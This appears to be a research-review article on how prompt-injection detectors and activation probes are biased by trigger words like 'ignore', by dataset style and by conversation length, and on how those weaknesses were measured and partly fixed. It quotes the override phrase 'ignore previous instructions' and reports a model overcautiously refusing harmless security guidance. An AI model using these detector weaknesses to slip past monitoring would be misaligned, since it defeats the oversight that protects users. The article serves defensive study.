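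A common defence is to put a detector in front of the model to classify each piece of text before the model acts on it. The application then blocks text flagged as malicious or sends it for a slower check. Naive Bayes spam filters count each word as independent evidence. Many prompt-injection detectors are instead small neural networks that process words in context, but they can still give one word far too much weight.

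### How "ignore" becomes a sign of attack

Attackers often tell a model to "ignore previous instructions". The word "ignore" also has many harmless uses. *The Autonomy Tax*, a 2026 paper on models trained to resist injections, gives the example of software documentation that explains how to ignore spacing differences between two versions of a file. But such sentences may be rare among the harmless examples in a training set.

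Suppose the training data contain 2,000 attacks, 400 of which include the word "ignore", and 10,000 harmless prompts, 10 of which include it. Then 98% of the training prompts with "ignore" are attacks. Now suppose a company uses the detector in a programming assistant, where one message in 1,000 is an attack and 1% of harmless messages contain "ignore". If attackers use the word as often as before, a million messages will include about 200 attacks and 9,990 harmless messages with the word, so only 2% of those messages are attacks. As with the malware collections, a test on held-out prompts from the same source would not reveal the problem.

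### Harmless prompts full of trigger words

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a test set called NotInject to measure these false alarms. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. The language model GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed words with no particular connection to attacks, which left 113 trigger words.

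GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. The topics range from everyday questions to programming, and some prompts are in Chinese or Russian. Li and Liu checked by hand that none contained an injection.

They tested five existing detectors and LlamaGuard3, Meta's general classifier for harmful content. The last row of the table shows the detector they trained themselves.

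| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The detectors in the first three rows also flagged most ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words can't explain all of their false alarms. ProtectAIv2's results are clearer evidence of trigger-word bias. It flagged 14% of ordinary prompts, 24% of prompts with one trigger word, and just over half of those with two or three.

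NotInject contains only harmless prompts, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%. This matters when interpreting ProtectAIv2's 57% accuracy, which Li and Liu describe as close to random guessing. LlamaGuard3 scored close to 100% but caught few attacks. The same caution applies to newer general safety classifiers. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while Qwen3Guard went from none to 3.5%, or only four prompts.

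### Retraining on harmless uses

The training data for Li and Liu's own detector started with about 76,000 prompts, mostly from 20 public datasets. They had added 435 synthetic attacks in formats that the datasets rarely covered, such as spreadsheets and web pages. This raised the share of attacks caught from 70.2% to 76.0%, but also raised false alarms on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%. The added attacks had no matching harmless examples, which apparently made the bias worse.

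Li and Liu found the biased words by giving the trained detector every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word or word fragment can't be an injection, so a malicious verdict revealed a bias. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless prompts that combined one, two or three of the flagged entries, and retrained the detector from scratch with these prompts included. The false-alarm rate on NotInject fell to 12.7%, and the detection rate rose slightly to 77.4%. Continuing to train the existing detector on the new prompts worked much less well, with a false-alarm rate of 31.9%.

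Li and Liu call the method "Mitigating Over-defense for Free", but it reduces false alarms by letting more attacks through. With 500 added prompts, the detector caught 80.6% of attacks but flagged 25.4% of NotInject. With 2,000, false alarms fell to 7.4%, but it caught only 71.1% of attacks. They chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on the same test sets they report, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. GPT-4o-mini also wrote both NotInject and the retraining prompts from the same instructions, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise that style of harmless prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues later published the work under a new name, *PIGuard* (2025).

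*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) suggests that the concern about style is justified. Shire and Kim also added harmless look-alikes to their detectors' training data. False alarms nearly disappeared on look-alikes written for the benchmark but remained common on security-related prompts from public collections. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data but still flagged about a third of these public prompts.

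Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three types of detector, and no threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false alarm rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. Even at the most favourable settings, the average false alarm rates were between 23% and 28%. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rates don't estimate what ordinary users would experience. They didn't test whether adding look-alikes from the public collections would help.

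Checking words one at a time can also miss a bias that appears only when certain words occur together. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a language model trained on examples of harmless security documentation. It followed instructions to override a timeout setting but refused guidance on how to "bypass certificate validation in development environments". The paper attributes the refusal to a trigger word combined with security vocabulary. A separate detector could learn the same combination, although this model was not one.

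### Leaving out a whole dataset

Entire datasets can also have a recognisable style. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including injections, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and requests for harmful information. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. A detector that recognises one of these eleven datasets by its formatting can label every prompt in it correctly without using the prompt's meaning.

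Fomin's detectors are probes, simple classifiers that take as input a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). He compared ordinary five-fold cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a probe on all the datasets except one and tests it on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. This means the chance that a probe rates a random harmless prompt as more likely to be an attack than a random real attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

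Six datasets came with their own test sets, which allows a direct comparison.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy after training on part of it | Accuracy after leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
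| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron row shows that false alarms on real emails rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the small gaps in the last two rows mean little.

Part of the overall fall in AUC may have causes other than dataset style. Leaving out a dataset can remove the only examples of a certain kind of attack. The combined AUC also compares scores from differently trained probes, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. Such shifts lower the combined AUC even if a probe ranks the prompts within each dataset well. On the other hand, 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates shared between harmless datasets, which made the leave-one-out test easier than it should have been.

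### Does the detector use the dataset's style?

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The activations therefore contain ample information about the source, but this doesn't prove that the attack detector uses it.

The weights provide more direct evidence. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into easier-to-interpret features, and compared each feature's weight before and after leaving out each dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost more than half their weight or changed sign when one particular dataset was left out. Stricter or looser cut-offs gave between 7 and 28 features.

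Removing those 14 features changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the fall in AUC.

Fomin also removed the 16 activation directions that best identified each prompt's dataset. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Information about a prompt's source seems to overlap with information about whether it is an attack, so it is hard to remove one without the other. He tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more influence, and none improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

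Changing how the probe reads the model helped more. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify it, then read the activations at the end of that instruction. In leave-one-dataset-out tests on 13 benchmarks, this raised the average AUC by up to about 4 points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin don't claim that the method closes the gap with cross-validation, and the gain was small for one of their three models.

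### Clues from the conversation

Language models that act as agents read emails, web pages and other tool outputs over many steps, which gives a detector more clues unrelated to the attack. Kale and Vishwanath studied probes on six models in AgentDojo, a simulation of banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The usual test compares moments just after an agent has read an injection with other moments in the same attacked conversations. Kale and Vishwanath also trained a classifier on only seven numbers, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output. Without access to the text or activations, it had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

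They then built two kinds of harmless examples for comparison. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a look-alike puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. At the default threshold, the standard probe flagged 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes (these and the following figures are medians over the six models).

Adding both kinds of example to the training data reduced these rates to 17% and 11%. Part of the improvement came from a better training procedure, but a detector trained with that procedure and without the new examples still flagged 59% and 95%. Adding only clean twins did little to reduce the rate for look-alikes, and adding only look-alikes left many clean twins flagged, so each kind of example corrected a different spurious correlation. The share of look-alikes flagged by a simple text-only classifier also fell, from 81% to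 4%.

These probes normally pass suspicious text to a slower second check. In simulated traffic where 1% of tool outputs are attacks, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs to that check, and the retrained probe would send 74,000.

The benefit again depended on how closely the test resembled the added examples. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the retrained probe still flagged 49% of them. In applications missing from the training data, false alarms stayed low, but the retrained probe didn't consistently catch more attacks. With a threshold set on the training applications, it caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 80% for the standard probe. With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, it caught 74%, compared with 87% for the standard probe.

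### Fixed tests and determined attackers

These experiments show that several detectors raise many false alarms on particular kinds of harmless text, and that testing on familiar datasets overestimates their accuracy. They don't measure how easily a determined attacker could evade the detectors, because nobody adapted the attacks to the detectors under test. False-alarm rates are a poor guide to how easy evasion is, since PromptGuard flagged almost every harmless prompt in NotInject but also caught 97% of the attacks in Li and Liu's tests.

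Fomin warns that a detector with a small gap between its cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out results may still be vulnerable to attacks designed for it, and he considers tests with adaptive attackers a separate requirement. He cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.
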